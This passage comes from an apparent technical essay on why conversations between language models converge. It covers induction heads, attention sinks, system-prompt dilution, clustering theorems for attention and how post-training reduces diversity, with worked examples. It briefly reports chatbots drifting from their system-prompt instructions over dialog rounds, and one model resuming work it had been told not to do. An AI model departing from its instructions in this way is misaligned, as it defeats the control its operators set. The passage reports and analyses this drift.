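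Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a spontaneous loop starts through one mechanism and then also activates the copying heads once there are a few repeats to copy. That is plausible, but they estimated each head's contribution from its output and didn't disable the heads to see whether the loops stopped. Heads can also compensate for each other. In informal tests on two sizes of GPT-2, disabling induction heads increased short-range repetition.

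#### Interventions on repetition

Yao, Yang and colleagues changed models' internal activity directly in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. They first found that middle and final layers most favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack" in all three models they tested: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then boosted individual features in those layers and labelled the ones that produced repetitive text "repetition features".

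Boosting these features increased repetition, while boosting ordinary features didn't. This comparison is partly circular because the researchers had selected the features for that effect. Switching the features off reduced repetition, which is more informative. The features show that a model represents repetition internally, but not that attention produces this representation.

In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provoked loops, mainly in models that process both images and text, and compared what each layer added from one token to the next. They found traces of the loop in the early layers. Damping the affected signals there cut the share of looping outputs by 57% on average and barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions. The share fell from 88% to 8% for one combination of model and input, but only from 32% to 28%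 for another.

This is fairly strong evidence that early activity helps to sustain loops. But the damping acts on the running total that attention heads and the other parts of each layer add to, so it doesn't show that attention in particular is responsible. The two studies' findings about different layers needn't conflict, since a signal can start in an early layer and have its largest effect on the output in a late one.

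The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward network, consists of simple units called neurons. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a causal analysis found that neurons active during repetition often amplify the signal from induction heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found partial support for such a link in Gemma-2B, where the neurons and heads are concentrated in some of the same layers. It found no strong alignment between the two in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

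*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that loops occur when induction heads overpower all the other attention heads. An author has since withdrawn a newer version of the paper, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

### First tokens, recent tokens and the system prompt

Attention also favours some positions regardless of the text there. One reason is the causal mask, which makes each token give zero weight to the tokens after it, so that the model can't use text it has yet to write. As a result, every token can draw on the first one, which can draw only on itself.

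Many heads give the first token a very large weight, which researchers call an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama 2 produces one. Heads in its first layer give more weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so all the weight goes to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark in its vector. Two neurons then respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the vector, and heads in later layers give it a high weight. Disabling neurons of this kind shrank those numbers in all four models tested, though the exact behaviour of the first layer was specific to Llama 2.

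Attention sinks don't show that the opening of a conversation has an outsized influence on its ending. A sink mainly absorbs a head's surplus attention and adds little to the output. The first token is also usually a start-of-text marker, which is the same in every conversation, so a sink can't explain why one conversation ends in gratitude and another in version numbers.

Yona and colleagues also proved that if a fixed beginning precedes more and more copies of one token, the vector for the last copy approaches the vector the token would have alone, so the influence of the beginning fades to nothing. In practice, the model starts to treat the copies as first tokens and breaks off into unrelated text, so a repeated word isn't necessarily a stable endpoint. Triggering the sink took between 450 and 4,000 copies, depending on the model, so a few dozen goodbyes probably wouldn't be enough.

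Attention may also favour recent tokens. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so how well they match depends partly on the distance between their tokens. Training can then produce heads that favour nearby text, which is often the best guide to the next word. In a conversation, the nearest complete message is the partner's latest one, so these heads would increase its influence on the reply. That last step is an inference from the layout of a conversation and would need measuring.

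#### The shrinking share of the system prompt

The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. Suppose it has 100 tokens and every message has 200. The table gives its share of a head's weight if its tokens score the same as all the others, 2 points higher, or 6 points higher:

| Messages so far | Same score | 2 points higher | 6 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 79% | 99.5% |
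| 8 | 6% | 32% | 96% |
| 30 | 2% | 11% | 87% |

The share falls in every column, but a head that strongly favours the instructions can keep most of its weight on them for 30 messages. How fast a real model's attention to its system prompt falls therefore depends on the scores it learned in training.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well chatbots kept to their instructions while talking to each other in pairs, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Popular models of the time, including LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute part of the drift to declining attention to the system prompt. They proposed a correction called split-softmax, which compared favourably with two strong baselines. The models tested are now several generations old, so the eight-round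 figure may not apply to current ones.

Evidence from more recent conversations is mixed. GPT-5.2 went back to building systems despite instructions not to, as the explanation predicts, but a habit strong enough to override the instructions at any point would also explain this. Kong and colleagues limited how much dialogue each model saw in a round, so the instructions had no obvious reason to keep shrinking as a share of the text it saw. The range of topics still narrowed.

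Losing the system prompt can free a model from its instructions, but it doesn't determine what the model does next. In most open-ended runs, the prompt is also little more than "You are a helpful assistant", so the model has few instructions to lose. The explanation is more useful for the minority of Anthropic's task-based conversations that reached the blissful state. If fading instructions were responsible there, repeating the task every few turns should make that state less common.

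### Looking for copying in long model conversations

Most of the evidence so far comes from single models. Kong and colleagues looked for induction in their model conversations by feeding the transcripts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recording its attention and predictions at each token. They had already identified its induction heads by giving it strings of random tokens repeated twice and ranking each head by how much attention it put on the token that a copying head should pick.

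They then searched selected rounds for words that had already occurred with different continuations. If "peaceful" had mostly preceded "silence" but sometimes "morning", for example, they compared the weight on the two kinds of place. They found 759 such cases:

- The top four induction heads gave an average weight of 0.214 to places with the usual continuation and 0.129 to the comparison places.
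- The usual continuation had a score 3.92 points higher on average, which corresponds to being about 50 times as probable. It was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of cases.
- Rounds in which the heads favoured the usual continuation more strongly were also rounds in which the model gave it a larger lead (r = 0.623).
- The preference of the top four heads grew slightly over the conversation (p = 0.038).

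In a wider scan of all the attention heads, some became more active over the conversation and others less, especially in later layers. Kong and colleagues treat the scan as descriptive because the pattern depends on the measure used.

These measurements show that the heads behave as expected on this kind of text, but they do much less to explain the narrowing. Any competent language model should prefer a word's usual continuation, so a large lead isn't specific to induction heads. The reported correlation and p-value imply that the analysis covered only about 20 rounds. The cases also came from within single rounds, so they are a poor test of copying across hundreds of rounds. The replay shows how Llama's heads respond to a transcript, but the heads of GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 may work differently. Kong and colleagues didn't disable any heads in this analysis, so the link to the narrowing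 is a correlation. Human conversations of the same length would make a useful comparison.

They also found that after 200 rounds, about 92% of the words that were most common at the start were still in use, compared with 17% of the rarest. Copying would produce this gap, but so would chance, because a word that occurs once in 40 rounds will often be missing from the last ten even without copying.

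#### Discouraging the model from copying

One of their 13 attempts to keep conversations varied is a better test of copying. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose each token, the program penalised candidates that would bring its message closer to those from the previous three rounds (up to six messages). This widened the models' vocabulary but did not make their conversations more varied in meaning. The average distance from the opening was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under normal sampling. Separate runs also became more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.214 to 0.108.

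In another test, the researchers removed GPT-4-mini's memory of older messages, which left it less text to copy. Again the vocabulary grew while both measures of variety in meaning fell.

If copying recent text were the main cause of the narrowing, both changes should have reduced it. Both tests have limitations. The first also replaced random sampling with always choosing the highest-scoring token, which by itself could make separate runs more alike, and there were only three runs per condition. Still, in both tests the models used new words but stayed on the same subjects.

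### Wording, themes and different endings

Copying explains verbatim loops well, such as GPT-5.2's repeated lines about climbing grades and the base models' list of errands. It is a weaker explanation for conversations that stay on a theme while the wording changes, such as those in which Claude Opus 4 describes cosmic unity in many different ways.

Attention heads may also copy earlier text approximately rather than word for word. Queries and keys come from vectors that can represent a word's meaning as well as its spelling, so in principle "gratitude" could match "thankful". *Induction Meets Biology* found that models trained on protein sequences detect approximate repeats with a mechanism that also covers exact ones. If language models do the same, attention could carry a theme from turn to turn. But this is also how a model stays on topic in an ordinary conversation, so it wouldn't explain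 why only some topics take over.

A larger problem is that copying preserves what is already in the conversation. The Claude conversations move from polite discussion to excitement and then to silence, and a model that only copied would have stayed at polite discussion. Bowman's attempts to prompt the apocalyptic style of the "infinite backrooms" mostly failed, which also suggests that copying is not a full explanation. Something else must have introduced the new material, though copying may have helped it spread.

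The mechanism alone also cannot explain why models end differently. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports that many circuits, meaning groups of components that work together, recur across models of different sizes and training runs. If induction heads are that common, they could help explain why so many models repeat themselves, but not why GPT-5.2 writes specifications and Opus 4 writes "Namaste". Perez and colleagues found that post-training moved the attractors of Mixtral and Llama 3 in the telephone game without changing the models' basic design. Heads in two models with the same design may still behave differently, but that difference would come from training, which changes the matrices that produce their queries, keys and values.

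This also makes it harder to separate attention from the corpus as a cause. Before training, the attention matrices are random, and only the mask and the weighted averaging are in place. Induction heads develop during training because text repeats itself and copying makes the next token easier to predict. The experiments that hid repeated phrases from GPT-2's attention show how much this repetition matters, because the output became far less repetitive with the same architecture and documents.

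## What the mathematics of attention clustering does and does not imply

Attention replaces vectors with weighted averages, and repeated averaging tends to make them alike. Mathematicians have proved that in a simplified transformer, under certain conditions, the vectors of all the tokens end up at the same point. These theorems describe what happens inside the model while it computes a single token, and a conversation takes thousands of such computations. The theorems therefore don't show that token clustering makes conversations between models converge, although it may be one reason they do.

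### Tokens as points on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, set out the standard version of the model. If the changes that the layers add to a token's vector are small, the vector moves almost smoothly from layer to layer, so the layer number can serve as a time t. Transformers also rescale their vectors to keep them from growing out of control. The model represents this by giving every vector a length of 1, which makes each token a point on a sphere. The points move according to

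dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ[(1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ]

- xᵢ is the position of token i, and dxᵢ/dt is its velocity.
- ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the dot product. For vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles.
- β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. At β = 0 all tokens count equally.
- Zᵢ is the sum of exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩) over all tokens k. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.
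- Pᵢ projects onto the tangent space at xᵢ, the flat surface that touches the sphere there. It removes the part of the average that points along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere.

The model uses the attention formula from the previous section, with the query, key and value matrices set to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. It has one attention head, no causal mask and no feed-forward layers.

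With two tokens at an angle θ, we can work out the speed by hand:

1. The first token gives the second the weight w = exp(β cos θ)/(exp β + exp(β cos θ)) and keeps the rest for itself.
2. Its own contribution points along its own vector, so the projection removes it.
3. The projection shortens the second token's vector to a length of sin θ, so the first token moves towards the second at speed w·sin θ.
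4. The second token moves towards the first at the same speed, which gives dθ/dt = −2w·sin θ.

The angle therefore shrinks at these speeds, in radians per unit of time:

| Angle | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 90° | 0.54 | 0.00025 |

When two tokens are 10 degrees apart, β hardly affects how fast they approach each other, but at 90 degrees they approach about 2,200 times more slowly with β = 9 than with β = 1. Going from 90 to 30 degrees takes about 1.8 units of time with β = 1 and about 460 with β = 9. One layer usually counts as one unit, so a network with a few dozen layers would end long before the tokens with β = 9 were 30 degrees apart.

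With many tokens and a large β, close neighbours therefore merge quickly into tight groups, and the groups barely attract each other. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved this for tokens that start in well-separated groups. The groups stay apart for a time of at least

(ε/n)·exp((1 − α)β)

where n is the number of tokens, ε measures how wide the groups are at the start, and α is roughly the highest dot product between tokens from different groups. For groups at right angles, α is close to 0, so raising β from 10 to 20 makes this minimum about 22,000 times longer.

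They also simulated five tokens on a circle with β = 4. Two groups formed by about t = 9 and lasted until about t = 356, then merged. This β is too small for any arrangement of five tokens in two or more groups to meet the theorem's separation condition, so the simulation shows the effect in a case the proof doesn't cover.

### What the theorems say

The most general theorem covers any finite number of tokens, any β of 0 or more, and spheres in at least three dimensions. Almost every starting arrangement leads to a single point as t goes to infinity. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, traces this result to earlier work on synchronisation and adds that a newer proof covers the circle. The argument relies on a quantity called the interaction energy:

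E = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

The energy never falls as the tokens move, and it is highest when they all coincide. The tokens can also come to rest in other arrangements, but those are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, so almost no starting points lead to them.

This theorem puts no limit on how long the collapse takes. A second theorem shows that the tokens' distance from their final point shrinks exponentially if they all start in the same half of the sphere, which random tokens almost surely do when there are no more tokens than dimensions. But the guaranteed rate becomes exponentially small as β grows.

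Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, replaced the separate tokens with a continuous cloud. For small enough β, the cloud collapses exponentially fast, provided its average position isn't exactly at the centre of the sphere. But for β of 100 or more, they found an unchanging arrangement that isn't a single cluster.

All these theorems use a value matrix that is the identity or close to it, which makes tokens attract each other. If we replace that matrix with its negative, tokens repel each other, and the same mathematics predicts that they spread out instead of clustering.

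#### With the causal mask

The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proved that, with this mask and an identity value matrix, the tokens converge to the first token's starting position from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the query and key matrices. The first token can attend only to itself and never moves. The second can move only towards the first, and the rest follow in turn.

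The first token is usually only a start-of-text marker, and the clustering result changes with the value matrix, so the result does not imply that the opening of a conversation decides its ending. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that the outcome depends on the direction ξ that the value matrix stretches most, called its top eigenvector. If the eigenvalue of ξ (the stretching factor) is positive and no other direction shares it, tokens should gather at two opposite points, ξ and −ξ. If it is negative, they should form loose clouds. Karagodin and colleagues found heads with a negative top eigenvalue in ALBERT, a trained language model.

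*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) has since proved part of the two-point conjecture. The proof allows the matrices to change from layer to layer, as they do in most real transformers, but it requires a symmetric value matrix with fixed eigenvectors and a special structure in the query and key matrices. The theorem in the main text also assumes that all earlier tokens have settled at one of the two points. It concludes that the next token keeps coming back arbitrarily close to one of them, except on one path.

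This is weaker than the convergence Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract, because a token could return again and again without staying. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet their assumptions exactly. They also give examples where a token ends up elsewhere, either because the top eigenvalue is negative or because the matrices keep changing too fast.

In some versions of the model, tokens may never settle. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) reports that tokens can keep moving in recurring patterns when the assumptions of one of its theorems fail.

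### Rank collapse in real transformers

If all the token vectors are identical and we stack them as the rows of a matrix, the matrix has rank 1, so researchers call this rank collapse. It would ruin a language model, because the model predicts each next token from the vector at the current position and would therefore make the same prediction after every token.

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in a trained model by passing a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2. The dot products between token vectors moved towards 1 over its 24 layers, and running it for 48 layers strengthened the effect. But the test used only one paragraph, and ALBERT is a favourable case. It uses the same weights in every layer, as the simplified model does, and it is built to fill in missing words rather than write replies.

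Several parts of a real transformer slow the collapse or prevent it. Residual connections, which add a layer's result to the old vector instead of replacing that vector, make a large difference. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work showed all tokens quickly lump together without them. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each gives both tokens equal weight. Attention then returns (0.5, 0.5) for both, so without a residual connection they are identical after one layer. With one, they become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the angle between them falls from 90 to 53 degrees. If we rescale them to length 1 and repeat the step, the angle falls to 28 degrees.

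The speed of clustering also depends on where the model rescales its vectors (normalisation). The equation above rescales them after attention. GPT and Llama models rescale only the copy that goes into attention, so the vectors themselves can grow longer, and a change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Rigollet compares the two methods in a symmetric version of the model, where every pair of tokens has the same dot product ρ. The gap 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) with the first method and like 1/t² with the second. Ignoring constants, the gap after ten units of time is about 0.000000002 with the first and 0.01 with the second.

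Multiple heads can move a token in different directions at once, and a head with a negative top eigenvalue may push tokens apart. But several heads don't guarantee that tokens stay spread out. Nguyen and colleagues ran 64 tokens through 5,000 identical blocks with four attention heads and random weights, and the tokens still tended to gather in two opposite clusters.

Feed-forward layers work on each token separately. They can enlarge small differences between tokens, but they can't separate two tokens whose vectors are already identical. The theorems above don't include these layers, so they don't show how much the layers delay collapse.

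Information about word order can prevent full collapse even in theory. In *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables*, Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues (2026) added each token's position in the text to the model. Tokens at different positions can then settle at different points, so the state with the highest energy no longer has to be a single cluster. A fixed prefix in the prompt can have the same effect. Their model shares its weights across layers, so it isn't a full transformer either.

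### From layers to turns

In all these results, t counts layers, and a model starts again at the first layer for every token it writes. (Programs store intermediate results to save work, but this doesn't change the computation.) The final vectors, where any clustering would be strongest, don't become the starting vectors for the next token. A conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each is therefore 6,000 short runs through the layers rather than one very long run. The limit of infinite t describes an infinitely deep network, so it doesn't directly describe a conversation at turn 30.

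Similar vectors within a run also don't imply similar messages over turns. In its loop about climbing grades, GPT-5.2 kept repeating "Different gym, different scale". A model must predict "gym" after the first "different" and "scale" after the second, so it needs different vectors at those two positions. If the vectors collapsed completely, the only possible loop would be a single repeated token, such as an emoji. The vectors in two conversations could also form equally tight clusters at different points on the sphere, and the models could then write about unrelated things.

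Of these papers, *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, by Geshkovski and colleagues, comes closest to connecting clustering with generated text. In one remark, it treats the final arrangement of token vectors as encoding the probabilities of the next token, so clustering would mean that only a few next tokens are likely. A chat model, however, computes those probabilities from the vector at the last position, not from the arrangement of all the vectors. Even if clustering did leave fewer likely tokens, they could differ between conversations. For example, a model can be nearly certain of the next word in both a tax form and a poem without the two texts becoming alike.

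#### Longer contexts

Rigollet's results on long contexts offer a better link, because a conversation adds tokens with every turn. When β stays the same, the attention weights flatten out as the context grows. In the symmetric model with ρ = 0.5 and β = 14, we can calculate the effect on one attention layer, leaving out the residual connection:

| Tokens in the context | Weight a token gives itself | Dot product between two outputs (rescaled to length 1) |
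|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85% | 0.58 |
| 6,000 | 15% | 0.98 |

Rigollet gives a sharp threshold for very long contexts. If β grows as γ·log n, where n is the context length, the layer's outputs all point the same way when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ) and stay as different as the inputs when γ is above it. Some language models, including Qwen models, already scale β with the logarithm of the context length.

The vectors inside a model could become more alike as a conversation gets longer. But the same would happen with a long report or a long conversation about a task, and most of Anthropic's task-based conversations did not reach the blissful state. Length alone therefore can't explain how conversations end.

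#### What would connect the two

To get from clustering in the layers to convergence over turns, an argument would have to establish each of these steps for trained models:

1. Token vectors cluster more as an open-ended conversation goes on, by more than the added length explains.
2. This clustering makes the next message less varied, and makes messages from conversations with different openings more alike.
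3. Those messages cause more clustering when the partner reads them, so the effect builds up.

Researchers could test the first step by replaying saved conversations through a model with public weights. After every turn, they would record the average dot product between token vectors (rescaled to length 1) in each layer. They would then compare the results with those from human conversations and task conversations of the same length.

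Testing the second step requires an intervention, because a repetitive text could produce similar vectors without the vectors having caused the repetition. The researchers could multiply the attention scores by a constant, which changes β but not the text, and generate many replies to the same saved contexts at different values of β. It would be evidence for the link if a lower β increased clustering and also made replies from different conversations more similar. The researchers would have to leave the induction heads unchanged, since a different β would also alter how strongly those heads copy. Letting the conversations continue with the changed β would test the third step.

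## Optimisation: similar solutions, rewards and the assistant character

An optimiser sets a model's weights before a conversation begins, and those weights determine how its attention heads and other parts behave. Optimisation could contribute to convergence by leading separately trained networks to similar solutions, or by teaching one model to favour a narrow range of replies. People often describe both as things rolling into valleys in a landscape, which causes confusion because "landscape" has three meanings.

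### Three meanings of "landscape"

During pretraining, every possible setting of the model's weights has a loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts the training text worse. The loss landscape is the loss across all these settings, and the optimiser moves downhill on it by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

Post-training often uses a reward instead, which is a score for each reply. Every setting of the weights has an average reward. These averages form another surface over the weights, and the optimiser climbs this one.

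When people describe a conversation as moving through a landscape, the points in that landscape are texts, and the conversation settles into a valley of likely ones. This is only a figure of speech, because no optimiser is running and nothing checks whether the conversation as a whole is becoming more probable or earning more reward.

In the earlier example, a conversation has a 2% chance per turn of becoming contemplative and a 1% chance per turn of changing back. Training could raise the second chance to 20% by changing the model's weights. Both chances stay fixed as a conversation moves between chat and contemplation. Its tendency to stay contemplative doesn't show whether the model's loss is high or low.

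An attractor in conversation is therefore not a minimum of the loss. Optimisation can affect the endpoint only through the weights it left behind.

### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

Two ideas from the study of neural networks suggest that the solutions different models learn have more in common in practice than they need to. Large networks have so many weights that very different settings can fit the same data about equally well, so two models could in principle reach the same loss with unrelated solutions.

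One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules among all those that fit. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, although a cubic curve can also fit those three numbers and then reach 100. If networks share this bias, they may agree even on inputs that the training data never covered.

The other is mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low loss often joins the solutions of separate training runs. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have a loss of zero, and so does every point between them on the curve ab = 1. The midpoint of the straight line between the two settings, (1.5, 0.75), has a loss of about 0.016. The network computes the same thing at every point on the curve, though its weights differ.

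Neither idea explains much about conversations. The loss only measures predictions on training text, which rarely includes a tenth goodbye, so two models with equal losses can still behave differently after one. Simplicity bias could help explain why so many models loop, since repeating the last message is about the simplest possible continuation, but it doesn't explain why their loops differ.

#### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

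In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim about similar solutions. Under this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations (the vectors they compute for their inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model handles text and another images.

One way to test it is to compare which items two models place close together. A vision model turns each of 1,024 captioned pictures into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. Researchers then list the ten nearest neighbours of every item according to each model. If four items appear on both lists, the overlap is 40%, whereas unrelated models would average about 1%. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the nearest ones.

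Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can inflate such scores. Vectors with more entries give a higher CKA even when they are unrelated. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the score for the best pair. To correct for both effects, the study repeatedly shuffled the captions to break their match with the pictures, and recomputed the score each time. If the real score is 0.50 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

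Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly place the same items close to each other, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements match.

Whether the overall arrangement converges is still in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend. When they compared models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, CKA rose or fell with model size in the same direction after the correction as before it. They regard global convergence as an open question.

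Another problem is that some of the similarity may not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that networks with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones. It concludes that trained models share a way of representing their input, partly because of their common architecture, but differ in how they turn that input into an answer.

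The cleanest evidence would come from training one language model several times with different random seeds and comparing the results. Shi and colleagues repeated training thousands of times, but only on two small theoretical models. The features that agreed across runs depended on the training procedure in one model and on the objective in the other, and tests on ordinary networks contradicted several of the predictions. Ko and Geiping used three seeds in their debates, but these were repeated conversations with the same weights, so they don't show what a second training run would have produced.

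#### From representations to endpoints

Even if models' representations did converge, their conversations might not. Agreement on picture captions doesn't show that models represent the late turns of an open-ended conversation alike, and models with the same representations can still respond differently. Suppose two models have identical vectors for a farewell, but one scores "say goodbye again" 3 and "stop" 1, while the other has the scores reversed. The first says goodbye again 88% of the time and the second 12%.

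Finally, any remaining differences would have to stay small instead of growing through feedback. In the debates, the models diverged even though they behaved similarly at the start.

### How a reward narrows the range of replies

Post-training offers a more direct route from optimisation to endpoints. Many methods maximise reward while penalising the model for departing from a reference model, usually the version from just before this stage. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective for a single prompt is

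Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the new probability of reply y, π_ref(y) is the old one, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the β in the equations for attention.) The best π follows in a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1).
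2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero: r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.
4. Taking exponentials gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose there are three acceptable replies:

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
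|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

The probabilities in the last column are the products 0.40·e¹⁰ ≈ 8,811, 0.35·e⁸ ≈ 1,043 and 0.25·e⁵ ≈ 37, each divided by their sum. Reply B is nearly as good as A, but its share drops from 35% to 11%. This is distribution sharpening, in which training moves probability from many acceptable outputs to a few.

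The effect compounds over several turns. If every turn offered the same choice independently, the chance of ten A's in a row would be about 0.01% before training and about 31% afterwards. Sharpening could therefore make repeated runs of one model end similarly, but it makes different models do so only if their rewards favour the same replies.

#### Does the penalty protect diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum is unique and gives every option a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But it prevents collapse only in a formal sense. Reply C has a nonzero probability in the table, but we would see it about once in 270 draws, and with β = 0.01 we would in practice never see it.

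*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty helps the model keep some of the base model's variety, but lowers its accuracy on the training tasks. Without the penalty, diversity keeps falling during training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the reward objective itself, and notes that trained models often settle on a few solutions even when others earn the same reward. This is probably because a model tries some solutions more often than others, so those solutions also get reinforced more often.

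### Measured losses of diversity

The narrowing in finished assistants can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have been equally likely, and the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the top option's score was more than 14 points above the alternative, which makes it over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that this failure gets worse at every stage of post-training.

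Karouzos, Tan and Aletras looked for the stage responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they used saved copies of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, drew 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. The copies come from separate lines of training that start from the same base model. Think learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, Instruct learned from more varied data, and RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept this much of the base model's diversity:

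| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Instruct's supervised training started from the version of Think that had already been through supervised training. The same kind of training therefore first cut diversity to 38% and then, with broader data, raised it to 62%. The data seem to matter at least as much as the method. Reinforcement learning also did little damage to diversity here, even though Think's version had no KL penalty and, according to the theory, leaving it out should be harmful.

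Think's short stories became more varied in wording (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied in meaning (0.54 to 0.20). Kong and colleagues saw the same combination in their 1,000-round conversations, so part of what they attributed to feedback could already be present in single replies.

Not all of this lost variety is harmful, because some of the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test.

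Studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, reduced it. That resembles the results for the Instruct line but not the Think line. A small set of examples can evidently give a model a recognisable habit. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

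#### Raters who prefer typical text

A reward could also favour ordinary text regardless of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias: people who compare answers for preference training systematically choose the more familiar one.

Suppose three replies are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α·log π_ref(y), which is larger for more likely text. By the formula, the new probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β, so the model becomes more predictable without getting any better. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the old probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04.

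Typicality bias might explain similarities between different developers' models, since people everywhere may prefer the familiar. The bonus for typical text depends on context, so it could apply to another ecstatic reply after ten ecstatic messages, even though few raters would call two chatbots exchanging spirals and "Namaste" typical. It is unknown whether a bias learned from ordinary questions carries over to such a context.

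### OLMo before and after each stage

To see whether any of this affects conversations, we need models that differ only in post-training. The MATS researcher's runs on OLMo's saved copies come close. Each copy had five runs, or seeds, of 30 turns:

- At step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated a list of what they could help with, followed by an ever longer chain of postscripts.
- At step 6,000, all five runs locked into verbatim loops. In one, the two copies kept telling each other that they were very welcome and asking what was on the other's mind.
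- After preference training the output was more varied. In the Instruct line, the supervised copy had produced only empty assistant phrases. The preference-trained copy produced a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward.
- Early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, the conversations were the richest, with physics, gene editing and the bioluminescence of the vampire squid.
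- By step 2,300, four of the five runs ended in contemplation, with lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

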